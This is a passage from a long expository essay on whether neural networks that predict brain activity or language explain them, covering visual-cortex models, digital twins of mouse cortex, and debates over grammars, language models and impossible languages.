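No numbers can satisfy all four conditions, since the first two make $a + b$ greater than $2t$, which is more than $t$. If we add a mixed cell that fires only for red circles, its activity is $xy$. The downstream cell can then compute the sum $x + y - 2xy$, which is 1 in the two cases that call for a press and 0 in the others.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found many such mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, behind the forehead. The mixed part of the activity was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they were relying on it. A list of what each cell responds to would have missed this, because a mixed cell is useful for what it adds to the others.

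Findings like these have led many neuroscientists to treat the population of cells, rather than the single cell, as the right unit of explanation. They describe the activity of 100 neurons, for example, as one point in a space with 100 dimensions, and study how the point moves. Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2012 with cells in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. The activity of single cells rose and fell in ways that were hard to match to the direction or speed of the arm, but the point representing the whole population followed a simple rotating path. Critics have since shown that cells that merely respond one after another can produce a similar rotation.

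Dimensionality reduction found tidy patterns in the chip too, which is a reason to share the critics' caution. The two views are also compatible. The bump in the fly's compass is a pattern across a population, yet each cell in the ring has a preferred heading that anybody can name. Researchers could also put the bump wherever they liked, because cells for similar headings are neighbours. In a monkey's cortex, cells with quite different roles often lie side by side, so pushing the population along its rotating path would require controlling a great many of them separately.

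## Whether a neural network that predicts the brain explains it

Neuroscientists can explain the fly's compass briefly, but nobody has an equally brief explanation of how a monkey's brain recognises a chair. Many vision researchers have therefore instead trained an artificial network to recognise objects, then checked whether the activity inside it resembles activity in the brain. The resemblance is often close enough to predict how nerve cells will respond to a new picture, but researchers disagree about whether such a prediction explains anything.

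### Fitting a network to a brain

Researchers start by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network. The network has no unit that corresponds to any particular nerve cell, so they try to build each cell's response out of many units:

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_j a_j\, m_j(x)$$

Here $m_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ for picture $x$, and $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted firing rate of the cell. Researchers choose the weights $a_j$ that best predict the firing rate on some of the pictures, then test the predictions on pictures they held back. This weighted sum is called a linear map, and it can only scale and add what the network has already computed. If every unit responded identically to a chair and a table, no choice of weights could predict the firing of a cell that responds differently to the two.

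A cell's response to the same picture also varies from one showing to the next. No model can predict that variation, so researchers score a model only against the variation that depends on the picture. If 80 per cent of the total variation in a cell's firing depends on the picture, and a model accounts for 40 per cent of the total, the model scores 50 per cent.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, applied this method to two macaques. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and 128 sites in V4 while the monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures. IT is the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and V4 supplies most of its input. The pictures showed boats, chairs, faces and other objects in many positions and sizes, on random backgrounds that gave no clue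 to the object.

The researchers first tested thousands of small networks. Those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 for networks chosen at random and 0.78 for networks optimised to recognise objects. The networks that were best at recognising objects predicted IT as well as networks that the researchers selected for predicting IT.

They then built a larger network with four layers, using pictures of entirely different objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted 51.7 per cent in V4, although the network had not been trained to resemble V4.

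Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT cells simply signal categories, in which case any model that gets the categories right would predict their responses. They used a hypothetical model that was given the category of every object. It predicted IT responses better than chance but worse than the network did, and it predicted almost nothing in V4.

Scores have since risen. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports median noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 in V4 and 0.88 in IT for a network trained to classify objects. Squaring these shows that the network accounts for about 90 and 77 per cent of the explainable variation, though studies don't all correct for noise in the same way.

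### A digital copy of the mouse's visual cortex

Other researchers train a network directly on brain recordings instead of on a recognition task. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes such models as digital twins of the visual cortex, because scientists can try out experiments on them.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 nerve cells in the visual cortex of 14 mice that were watching videos. They used more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice to train a shared core, which converts video into visual features. Other parts of the model account for where the mouse is looking, how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are. A final step predicts each cell's activity using 512 weights and a position in the visual field. To model a new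 mouse, the researchers keep the core fixed and fit only the other parts.

With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the model reached a median correlation of 0.65, or about 42 per cent of the explainable variation. Networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour to do as well. The shared core also improved predictions of responses to moving stripes, flashing dots and noise patterns, which the researchers had not used in training.

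They also repeated a classic experiment on the model. They showed patterns of various orientations to the mice and to the model, and worked out which orientation each cell preferred. For the 11 per cent of cells with the strongest preferences in the model, the preferred orientations in the mice and the model typically differed by 4 degrees. The 512 weights also carried some information about anatomy. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of 11 anatomical types a cell belonged to with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

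### One black box in place of another

If a student asked why a certain cell in a mouse's brain responds to one video and not another, "Because of these 512 weights on the output of this core" would be accurate for the model but wouldn't help the student understand. *Predicting the Brain Doesn't Mean Understanding It*, by the cognitive neuroscientist Leyla Tarhan, separates two things that researchers call understanding. One is accounting for variation in the data, which the model does well. The other is comprehension, which means reducing a system to principles that a person could explain in fairly plain language. Tarhan would accept accounting for somewhat less of the variation in exchange for more comprehension.

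Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, point out that the complaint may concern either the network or the linear map. Someone who understood every unit in the network would still have to make sense of a nerve cell whose predicted response is 0.3 times the activity of one unit, minus 0.2 times that of another, plus small contributions from a thousand more.

The network is easier to investigate than the brain, though, because experiments are far easier to run on a network than on an animal. Wang and colleagues modelled one mouse, and anatomists later sliced up its brain to map the wiring. People can still use the model to run simulated experiments on that mouse's visual cortex, which could help them find a simpler explanation.

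### Chirimuuta on prediction and understanding

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists used to be able to pursue prediction and understanding together, because the models that predicted brain activity best were often simple enough to understand. Artificial networks now predict far better than models written by hand, but even their makers can't follow how they reach a prediction. Choosing the better predictor therefore means giving up some understanding. Chirimuuta uses de Regt's standard for understanding, which is whether scientists can foresee roughly what follows from a model.

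One example comes from devices that read a person's intended movement from the motor cortex and use it to move a robotic arm. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues proposed a method that assumes each cell has a preferred direction $\theta_i$ and fires at a rate

$$r_i = b + k\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

when the intended direction is $\theta$. The method draws an arrow for each cell, pointing in its preferred direction and as long as its firing rate, and adds up the arrows.

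Take four cells that prefer right, up, left and down, with $b$ and $k$ both equal to 10. For a movement up and to the right, at 45°, the first two cells fire at about 17 and the other two at about 3. The arrows add up to 14 to the right and 14 upwards, which gives 45° again. Now add a second cell that prefers right. Anyone can see, before doing the sum, that the answer will swing towards the right. (It comes out at about 24°.)

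According to Chirimuuta, neuroscientists no longer believe that typical cells follow the cosine rule or that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Yet they used the method for nearly three decades, partly because the brain compensates for the error from uneven directions when a person uses such a device in real time. Newer decoders are more accurate but harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding often comes from models that aren't literally true, much as Potochnik says of idealisations, so the most accurate model may not be the one that best helps people understand.

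This shows that a model can predict the brain well without helping people understand it, and that in some areas this has happened. A laboratory can still pursue both prediction and understanding by keeping two models. Suppose a simple formula accounts for 30 per cent of a cell's explainable variation and a network for 60 per cent. The researchers then know that the formula misses at least half of what it could have captured, and they can look for the pictures on which the two models' predictions differ most. They would have to choose between prediction and understanding only if no simple model ever came close to the network.

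### Cao and Yamins on runnable abstractions

Yamins, who worked on the 2014 study, and the philosopher Rosa Cao have defended such networks in two papers. The first, *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), argues that some networks meet the mechanists' requirement that a model's parts and their dependencies correspond to those of the real system.

Every description of a brain leaves something out, and it is hard to tell whether what is missing is essential. Cao and Yamins therefore ask for a *runnable* abstraction, one that takes in the same kind of input as the brain, including new examples, and produces the behaviour being explained. A diagram with boxes labelled V1, V4 and IT doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't take in an image and recognise a chair. A network that does this must have kept enough detail for the task, even if it has no spikes or chemistry.

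Cao and Yamins also defend the linear map. Two monkeys don't have matching cells in IT either, so neuroscientists need a similar map to predict one monkey's cells from another's. If they accept that map between animals, they should accept one between an animal and a network. Linear maps are also strict enough to distinguish brain areas, since V4 in one monkey resembles V4 in another more than it resembles IT in the same monkey. Cao and Yamins admit that nobody had yet collected enough data to establish which kind of map is right, and that a linear one is probably a little too loose, because it could turn a population with many cells for faces into one with few.

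By their standard, good predictions alone don't make a network an explanation. They give the example of networks that predict a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence, which don't meet the standard. They also rule out a huge network with a single layer, even if it did everything the visual system does, because it would have nothing like the brain's series of areas.

The second paper addresses the complaint that nobody can understand these networks. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a short formula describes many cells fairly well:

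$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}\,\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta)\big)$$

This formula describes a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Changing $\theta$ turns the stripes and changing $f$ makes them finer or coarser, so a reader can picture what the cell prefers. A deep network predicts V1 better, but nobody can picture its responses this way. Cao and Yamins concede this, and see no good reason to expect such a formula for the rest of the visual system.

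Cao and Yamins offer another way to understand a system, which is to ask why it had to turn out as it did. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to pass on pictures accurately while keeping its total activity low. Its units came to prefer striped patches much like those that V1 cells prefer, though nobody had built in that preference. This suggests that V1 has such cells because they represent natural scenes efficiently. Cao and Yamins argue similarly that cells in V4 and IT respond as they do because an animal with this kind of brain needs such responses to recognise objects. Their explanation resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, which is based on the learning recipe, but they add that the task rules out most of the alternatives.

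Whether a task does this depends on how hard it is. Cao and Yamins call task $A$ harder than task $B$ if every system that solves $A$ also solves $B$. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of systems that solve each task, then

$$S_A \subseteq S_B$$

Many networks can distinguish a square from a circle on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Some researchers infer from this that two systems that both pass the harder test are more likely to be alike inside.

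The inequality doesn't quite establish that. A smaller set can still contain two very different solutions, just as birds and bats both fly but have wings that are built differently. Among the 50 models of the fly's motion detectors, some that preferred opposite directions did the task almost equally well. Cao and Yamins can reply that detecting motion is a fairly easy task, and they accept that some brain structures may be accidents of history. Researchers have to measure how alike the solutions to a hard task are.

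Cao and Yamins also borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, where realists say that the success of a false theory would be a miracle. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if a network trained only on labelled pictures predicted V4 and IT without sharing anything important with them. The strength of this argument depends on how often dissimilar networks succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that networks with some feature of the brain get a high score 90 per cent of the time, and networks without it 5 per cent of the time. Someone who began 50 per cent sure that a network had the feature should be 95 per cent sure after seeing a high score. If networks without the feature got a high score 80 per cent of the time, that person should be only 53 per cent sure.

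For many details of a network's design, the second case seems closer to the truth. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared networks with different architectures and found that, after training and fitting, they predicted human visual areas equally well. All of these networks had many layers of filters that each look at a small part of the picture, so the result still fits the idea that the brain shares this broad plan. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) question part of this plan. They trained networks directly on brain scans and found that a network could predict four visual areas accurately without arranging them in sequence.

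### Networks that fail psychological experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that high prediction scores can be misleading. Psychologists usually change one property of a picture at a time to find out which property matters. Prediction studies mostly use pictures in which many properties change together. A network may therefore predict a cell's response by using a property that accompanies the one the cell responds to.

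Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs either can identify an object, so the researchers used software to make pictures in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these pictures briefly to people, gave them to standard networks, and asked both to choose among 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22 per cent of the time and otherwise chose the texture.

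Networks of this type predict visual cortex well, yet they can rely on texture, a cue that people mostly ignore. A linear map from the network's units to brain responses can hide this difference, because texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs and the map can give zero weight to units that don't help predict the responses.

In one of the many commentaries published with Bowers's article, Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. If ResNet-50 fails a test, researchers have learned that one hypothesis is wrong and can write a better one. Colaço and colleagues similarly treat the texture result as an objection to specific models. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with arbitrary textures, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 Google researchers reported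 87 per cent for a vision model with 22 billion weights.

This reply seems right, but it also limits what supporters can claim. If they count a failure only against the network that failed, they can't count a high score in favor of the whole approach. Bowers and colleagues are also right about method, because researchers discovered the preference for texture by separating it from shape, and couldn't have found it from a score on ordinary photographs.

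### What a high score supports

A high score on pictures that researchers held back from training is direct evidence that the model can forecast responses to similar pictures. Wang and colleagues extended this evidence to several new kinds of pattern. Such forecasts can be valuable without explaining anything. For example, an experimenter can use them to choose which videos to show a mouse.

The score is weaker evidence that the network and the brain represent the same things. If a linear map from the network predicts the responses of a group of cells well, then most of the information those cells carry about the pictures is easy to read out from the network. The reverse doesn't follow, because the network may represent much that the cells don't.

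A good fit also does not show that a layer of the network does the same job as the brain area it predicts. Colaço and colleagues describe a test by Sexton and Love (2022), who converted recorded brain activity into activations, inserted them into a network and checked whether it could still recognise objects. If each layer did the same job as one brain area, activity from an early area should have worked best in an early layer. But even activity from early areas worked only in a late layer.

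To show that the same pressures shaped a network and a brain, researchers must compare networks trained on different tasks, preferably with the same architecture. *STSBench* describes how Mineault and colleagues did this for the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that deals largely with motion. They compared networks trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate its own movement, and concluded from the fits that the pathway is optimised for estimating self-motion. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that, for most training tasks, the layer that best matched V4 came later in the network than the layer that best matched V1. But for some tasks, such as solving jigsaws or finding edges, the same layer matched both areas best, as it did in a network with random weights. The order therefore depended partly on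 the training task, not only on the architecture.

These comparisons can rank only the tasks that researchers have tried, and a monkey uses its eyes for far more than any network has been trained to do. They still provide evidence about why a brain area works as it does. The model of the mouse's cortex can't provide this by itself, however high its score, because it was trained only to predict the recordings. It can show which patterns a cell prefers, but not why a mouse would need such a cell.

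## Grammars, language models and the explanation of language

Unlike vision researchers, linguists have been writing compact theories of sentence structure since the 1950s, but they have had machines that use language fluently for only the last few years.

A grammar can explain which questions English speakers accept. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences might conclude that speakers move the first "is", or that they move the "is" of the main clause. For "The man who is tall is happy", the first rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which English speakers reject, and the second gives "Is the man who is tall happy?", which they accept. The correct rule treats "the man who is tall" as a unit, so it depends on phrases and not just on the order of the words.

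A few lines are enough to describe how phrases nest:

$$S \to NP\ VP \qquad NP \to Det\ N\ (PP) \qquad PP \to P\ NP \qquad VP \to V\ PP$$

A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A noun phrase consists of a determiner such as "the", a noun and, optionally, a prepositional phrase, which contains another noun phrase. These rules generate "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". Because noun phrases can contain other noun phrases, the rules also generate "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" and longer phrases without limit. With ten nouns, three prepositions and "the", they give 9,310 possible subjects of up to three nouns. Adding the rule that a verb agrees with the first noun of its subject produces correct agreement for nearly all of them.

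Such a grammar is a short explanation of which sentences speakers accept, and it covers an unlimited number of cases and answers what-if questions. But in 1921 the linguist Edward Sapir warned that "all grammars leak". In "a number of people are waiting", the verb agrees with "people" and not with the first noun, "number". Most English speakers would say "I gave the library a book" but not "I donated the library a book". Linguists can handle these cases by adding notes to the entries for "number" and "donate", but every note makes the description longer. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) write in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that systems built from explicit rules often failed to capture the exceptions in language as people use it. A grammar of this kind also doesn't explain what a cabinet is or why a speaker would mention one.

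### Competence and performance

"The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules for English relative clauses, yet most people can't follow it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. In 1965 Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and other factors. A grammar is a theory of competence, so a sentence that people can't understand because their memory is limited isn't a counterexample to it.

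Futrell and Mahowald report that people produce the right verb form 85 per cent of the time in sentences like the one about the keys. The language model GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence with a plural subject, and in 79 per cent of those with a singular subject. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that people's mistakes differ in kind from the network's, because people slip despite having error-free knowledge, while the network has only its error-prone behaviour. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists infer people's competence from their behaviour too, and could draw the same inference about a network.

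That inference seems fair, but it needs a check, because a linguist who can blame any awkward sentence on performance can never be proved wrong. The sentence about the rat passes, because the difficulty disappears once people have a pencil and some time. For a network, researchers could examine the activations when it picks the wrong verb. If they still represent the subject as plural and a later step fails to use this information, the mistake is much like a slip. If they represent the subject as singular, the network has misanalysed the sentence.

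Linguists deliberately leave speakers' mistakes out of a grammar, so it predicts perfect agreement where people get it right 85 per cent of the time. Explaining what speakers actually say requires both the grammar and an account of memory and attention, which may be much longer than the grammar.

### The English past tense

Linguists and network builders first argued over these questions in the 1980s, in a dispute about a very small part of English, the past tense. Most verbs form it by adding "-ed", but about 180 don't. Young children often say "went" at first, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually settle on "went". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise the words they hear, then discover the rule and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

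In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that went through similar stages without containing a rule. It took in the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense through a single layer of adjustable connections. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later got them right again.

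In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network's errors came from a sudden rise in the share of regular verbs in its training, from 20 to 80 per cent, and that a child's vocabulary doesn't change so abruptly. The network received only sounds, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although people say "rang" and "wrung". It also failed on about a third of the regular verbs it hadn't seen before, and for "mail" it produced something like "membled". A network of this type could learn just as well to form the past tense by reversing the sounds of every verb, which no human language does. Pinker thought that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

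Some of these objections applied only to that network. Rumelhart and McClelland had coded each word as an unordered set of sounds, each with its neighbours, so "came" became three overlapping fragments. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Pinker and Prince spent much of their critique on this coding as though all networks had to use it, and that later researchers dropped it. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a newer type of network that takes in and produces sounds in order. It learned nearly all its training verbs and handled almost all new regular ones correctly.

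But the next year Maria Corkery and colleagues retrained that network several times and compared it with people's judgments of invented verbs. The match varied between training runs, and even the combined runs matched people less well than an older rule-based model. Networks can form the English past tense, but the evidence that they do it the way people do is weak. Pinker and Prince's complaint about reversed sounds also remains unanswered, and linguists now make a similar complaint about language models.

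### Working simulations and theories

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a trained neural network is neither a theory of cognition nor a simulation of one, though it may help people develop a theory. Few psychologists would accept a sealed box as a theory of reading because it read words aloud and made the same errors as people. Even if they opened the box, found thousands of weights and learned how the builder had trained it, they would not know which of its properties made it read like a person and which were incidental.

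Pinker and Prince, for example, treated Rumelhart and McClelland's coding of sounds as part of the theory, while Futrell and Mahowald treat it as one choice among many. The network works the same way in either case, so running it can't show which view is right, and somebody has to state what the theory is. McCloskey suggested using networks as biologists use laboratory animals, which are easier to study than people and may work similarly but aren't theories of people.

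Mark Seidenberg, who had built a well-known network for reading words aloud, defended the approach using Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. As Goldsmith (1998) summarises it, a descriptive theory gives a systematic account of the phenomena, while an explanatory theory also derives them from more general principles. Seidenberg thought that a few principles about how networks learn might explain reading, the past tense and much else, even if no single network amounted to a description anyone could read. If so, the theory consists of those learning principles, and the trained network is one of their consequences.

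### Whether a language model is a theory of language

Chomsky made a broader complaint in 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, that researchers who apply statistics to language had adopted a new notion of success. Norvig quotes his description of it, "approximating unanalyzed data", in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Chomsky has compared this to replacing physics experiments with endless video of what happens outside the window. A large enough computer could learn from the video to predict the next scene without anyone discovering a law of motion.

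Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, agreed that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but counted it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Norvig also thought Chomsky valued theory too much and facts too little. They disagreed more deeply about whether a short theory exists. *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011), a notice in The Kurzweil Library, quotes Norvig's view that nature's black box "cannot necessarily be described by a simple model".

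One of Chomsky's early arguments has failed. In 1957 he wrote that any statistical model would rule out both "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", because neither had ever occurred. That is true of a model that only counts the word sequences it has seen. Around 2000 Fernando Pereira built a model that also grouped words into classes, and it assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the reversal.

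Chomsky was right, however, that probability and grammaticality are different. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the words in the first are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is".

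Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, goes much further than Norvig, arguing that these models implement genuine theories of language and undermine strong claims that language is innate. Scientists accept large computer models as theories in other fields, such as hurricane forecasting, but a forecaster can point to the variables that stand for pressure and humidity, and nobody can do this for most of a language model's weights. McCloskey's objection therefore still applies to the trained model. It is weaker against the recipe, since "a general learner that predicts the next word will acquire grammar" is a short claim that could have turned out false.

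In a 2023 reply, Katzir argued that language models are poor theories of human language because they do not distinguish competence from performance, or ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones, and do not explain why human languages share certain restrictions. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz add that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than these models. A model trained on a trillion words, for example, receives 10,000 times as many as a child who hears 100 million.

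Chesi (2025) also denies that the models refute Chomsky's tradition. He thinks they support several of its key intuitions, but he wants its practitioners to be more rigorous. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, Hao (2025) replies that the field's trouble comes from its limited social ambitions and has little to do with rigour.

Chomsky's best-known argument depends on how much language children hear. He thinks they hear too little to learn from that alone that, to form a question, they should move the "is" of the main clause. He concludes that they are born with a Universal Grammar that excludes the wrong rule. Futrell and Mahowald accept that every learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be a strict rule or specific to language. Networks large enough to memorise their training data often generalise well, because training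 favours simpler solutions without ruling out others.

They cite an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues that tests this directly. The researchers trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fitted the text equally well. The models still preferred "the key to the cabinets is" to "the key to the cabinets are". Earlier networks had failed a similar test on forming questions, because they learned to move the first verb instead of the main verb. When Ahuja and colleagues used the same question data with a more realistic training objective, the networks learned the correct rule.

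This shows that a learner without a built-in grammar can prefer the rule that people prefer. It doesn't show that children learn in the same way, or that such a learner could acquire this preference from a child's experience. Linguists can study the effect of less data cheaply. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity for training a small research model costs about 36 cents. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that models trained under plausible conditions and tested carefully can help researchers evaluate linguistic hypotheses. This is close to the role McCloskey had in mind. Futrell and Mahowald similarly hold that language models are useful to linguists as model systems but don't replace linguistic theory.

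### Languages that no child could learn

If a network can learn any pattern, we learn little about English from its success with English. Critics compare such networks to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, circles upon circles that could reproduce any planet's path. Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". In this debate, an impossible language has rules that no human language has and that children supposedly couldn't learn, such as a rule that places a word by counting.

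Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by turning a collection of English text into impossible languages. In some, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended only on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed sentences. In the subtlest, they removed the ending from verbs such as "cleans" and put a marker for singular or plural four words or tokens later, as in "He clean his very messy books S". They trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each language and compared these models with ones trained on English or something very close to it.

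They measured how surprised each model was by every token in new sentences from its own language:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model that always divides its probability equally among 32 tokens has an average surprisal of 5 bits and a perplexity of 32.

Models trained on the normal version of the language had the lowest perplexity in every group. Random shuffles produced the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences, then shuffles within small windows. Reversed sentences came much closer to English. The differences were minimal for the counting languages, so the researchers compared how well the models predicted the markers alone. Models trained on the normal version did best, but the others also learned to predict the markers in the right places.

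Part of this result was inevitable. Ten different tokens can stand in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders, so a random order adds up to 22 bits that no learner could predict, which can multiply the perplexity by 4.5. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the impossible languages which models find hard are simply more complex or random. The objection is a good one for random shuffles, but not for reversal, because the probability of a sentence is the same whether one multiplies it out forwards or backwards:

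$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

Fixed shuffles keep all the information in a sentence, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on the original and shuffled versions. If a model does worse on the shuffled versions, we learn something about the model.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning that it learns best when words that help predict each other are close together. People may have a similar bias. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* examines how much information from the earlier part of a message is needed to predict the rest. It notes that a learner with a limited ability to learn long-range dependencies will favour languages in which this amount is low. This would be a short but incomplete explanation of why languages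 have some of their structure.

*Anything Goes?* (2025) later extended the method to languages from several families, and found that the models didn't learn all real languages better than all impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that results for each real language were similar to those for its own impossible variants, and concluded that if perplexity measures ease of learning, the models lack the human biases. Comparing perplexities between languages is risky, however, because a language that packs a whole phrase into one word will have words that are harder to predict. Comparing a language with an altered version of itself avoids most of this problem, so the finding about variants is stronger evidence that the models lack the human biases.

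*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found an advantage for natural language. The final loss was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 when the position of negation depended on whether a sentence had an odd or even number of words, and 1.81 for reversed text. But the study trained each model only once, and its gap between natural and reversed text is much larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found.

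The evidence about people is also uncertain. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2003 experiment in which German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese and invented ones, such as putting a negation marker after the third unit of a sentence. They learned both kinds equally accurately, although brain scans showed activity in different places. The strongest claim, that language models learn every impossible language as easily as English, now looks false. But the models' main bias seems to be toward keeping related words close together, and they learn to count words quite well, so they don't yet explain why human grammars don't rely on counting.

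### Reading syntax out of a network

Even if a language model isn't a theory of language, it might contain one that researchers could extract. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for syntax trees in the vectors that a model assigns to words. In a tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" links directly to "are", while "cabinet" reaches "are" only through "to" and "keys". The distance from "keys" to "are" is therefore one link, and the distance from "cabinet" to "are" is three, though "cabinet" and "are" stand side by side. Hewitt and Manning searched for a single table of weights $B$ such that, in every sentence,

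$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$. They called this a structural probe. From the distances in BERT, a Google model of the time, they could recover about 82 per cent of the links in trees that followed linguists' conventions. A control network with random weights in its upper layers gave about 60 per cent, so much of the score didn't depend on anything those layers had learned, but the rest did.

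A probe can find information that the model never uses, so more recent work relies on interventions. Kallini and colleagues ran a model on two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied the activations at one position from the plural run into the singular one. If the model then predicted a plural marker, those activations carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. This information was at the subject in the early layers, and at the word just before the marker from about the third layer onwards. The models trained on counting languages learned the same solution, even though the rule in those languages is unnatural.

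In 2025 Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald used such interventions to test one of the better generalisations in syntax. Linguists treat questions and relative clauses as two cases of one pattern. In both "What did the mechanic fix?" and "the car that the mechanic fixed", the thing fixed comes early and leaves a gap after the verb. The researchers found that the models process the two constructions in partly shared ways, but that the sharing depends on how frequent the constructions are and which words begin them. Other researchers have found grammatical concepts that a model shares across quite different languages.

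Futrell and Mahowald regard these methods as the most promising, but warn that one that is flexible enough can find structure that isn't there. They doubt that anyone will find a tidy textbook algorithm in a language model or a brain. In *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), a reply to their original article, Thomas McCoy is more open to the idea that the models have learned the kind of formal structure that Chomsky's tradition describes. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking victory for that tradition if they have. Nobody has yet used these tests, or circuit tracing, to write out the whole grammar of a language model.

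Findings so far suggest that a grammar can be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, one that helps people predict and change what a model does even if no single part of the model corresponds to it. Researchers thought to test whether questions and relative clauses share a mechanism only because linguists already had a theory that grouped them together.

### Which part of language has a short description

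In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) roughly estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned. For each kind of knowledge, they estimated a learner's uncertainty at the start and subtracted the uncertainty that remains at the end.

| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
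| Sounds of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809 to 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, equivalent to the text of two or three books. Word meanings make up 96 per cent of it, assuming 40,000 words and idioms with one bit for each of 300 dimensions of meaning. On this estimate, all of English syntax takes fewer bits than the meanings of three words.

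The figure for syntax is so low because of what it measures. Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English, and counted the ways of grouping the words of each into pairs of phrases. For $n$ words, the number of groupings is

$$C_{n-1} = \frac{1}{n}\binom{2n-2}{n-1}$$

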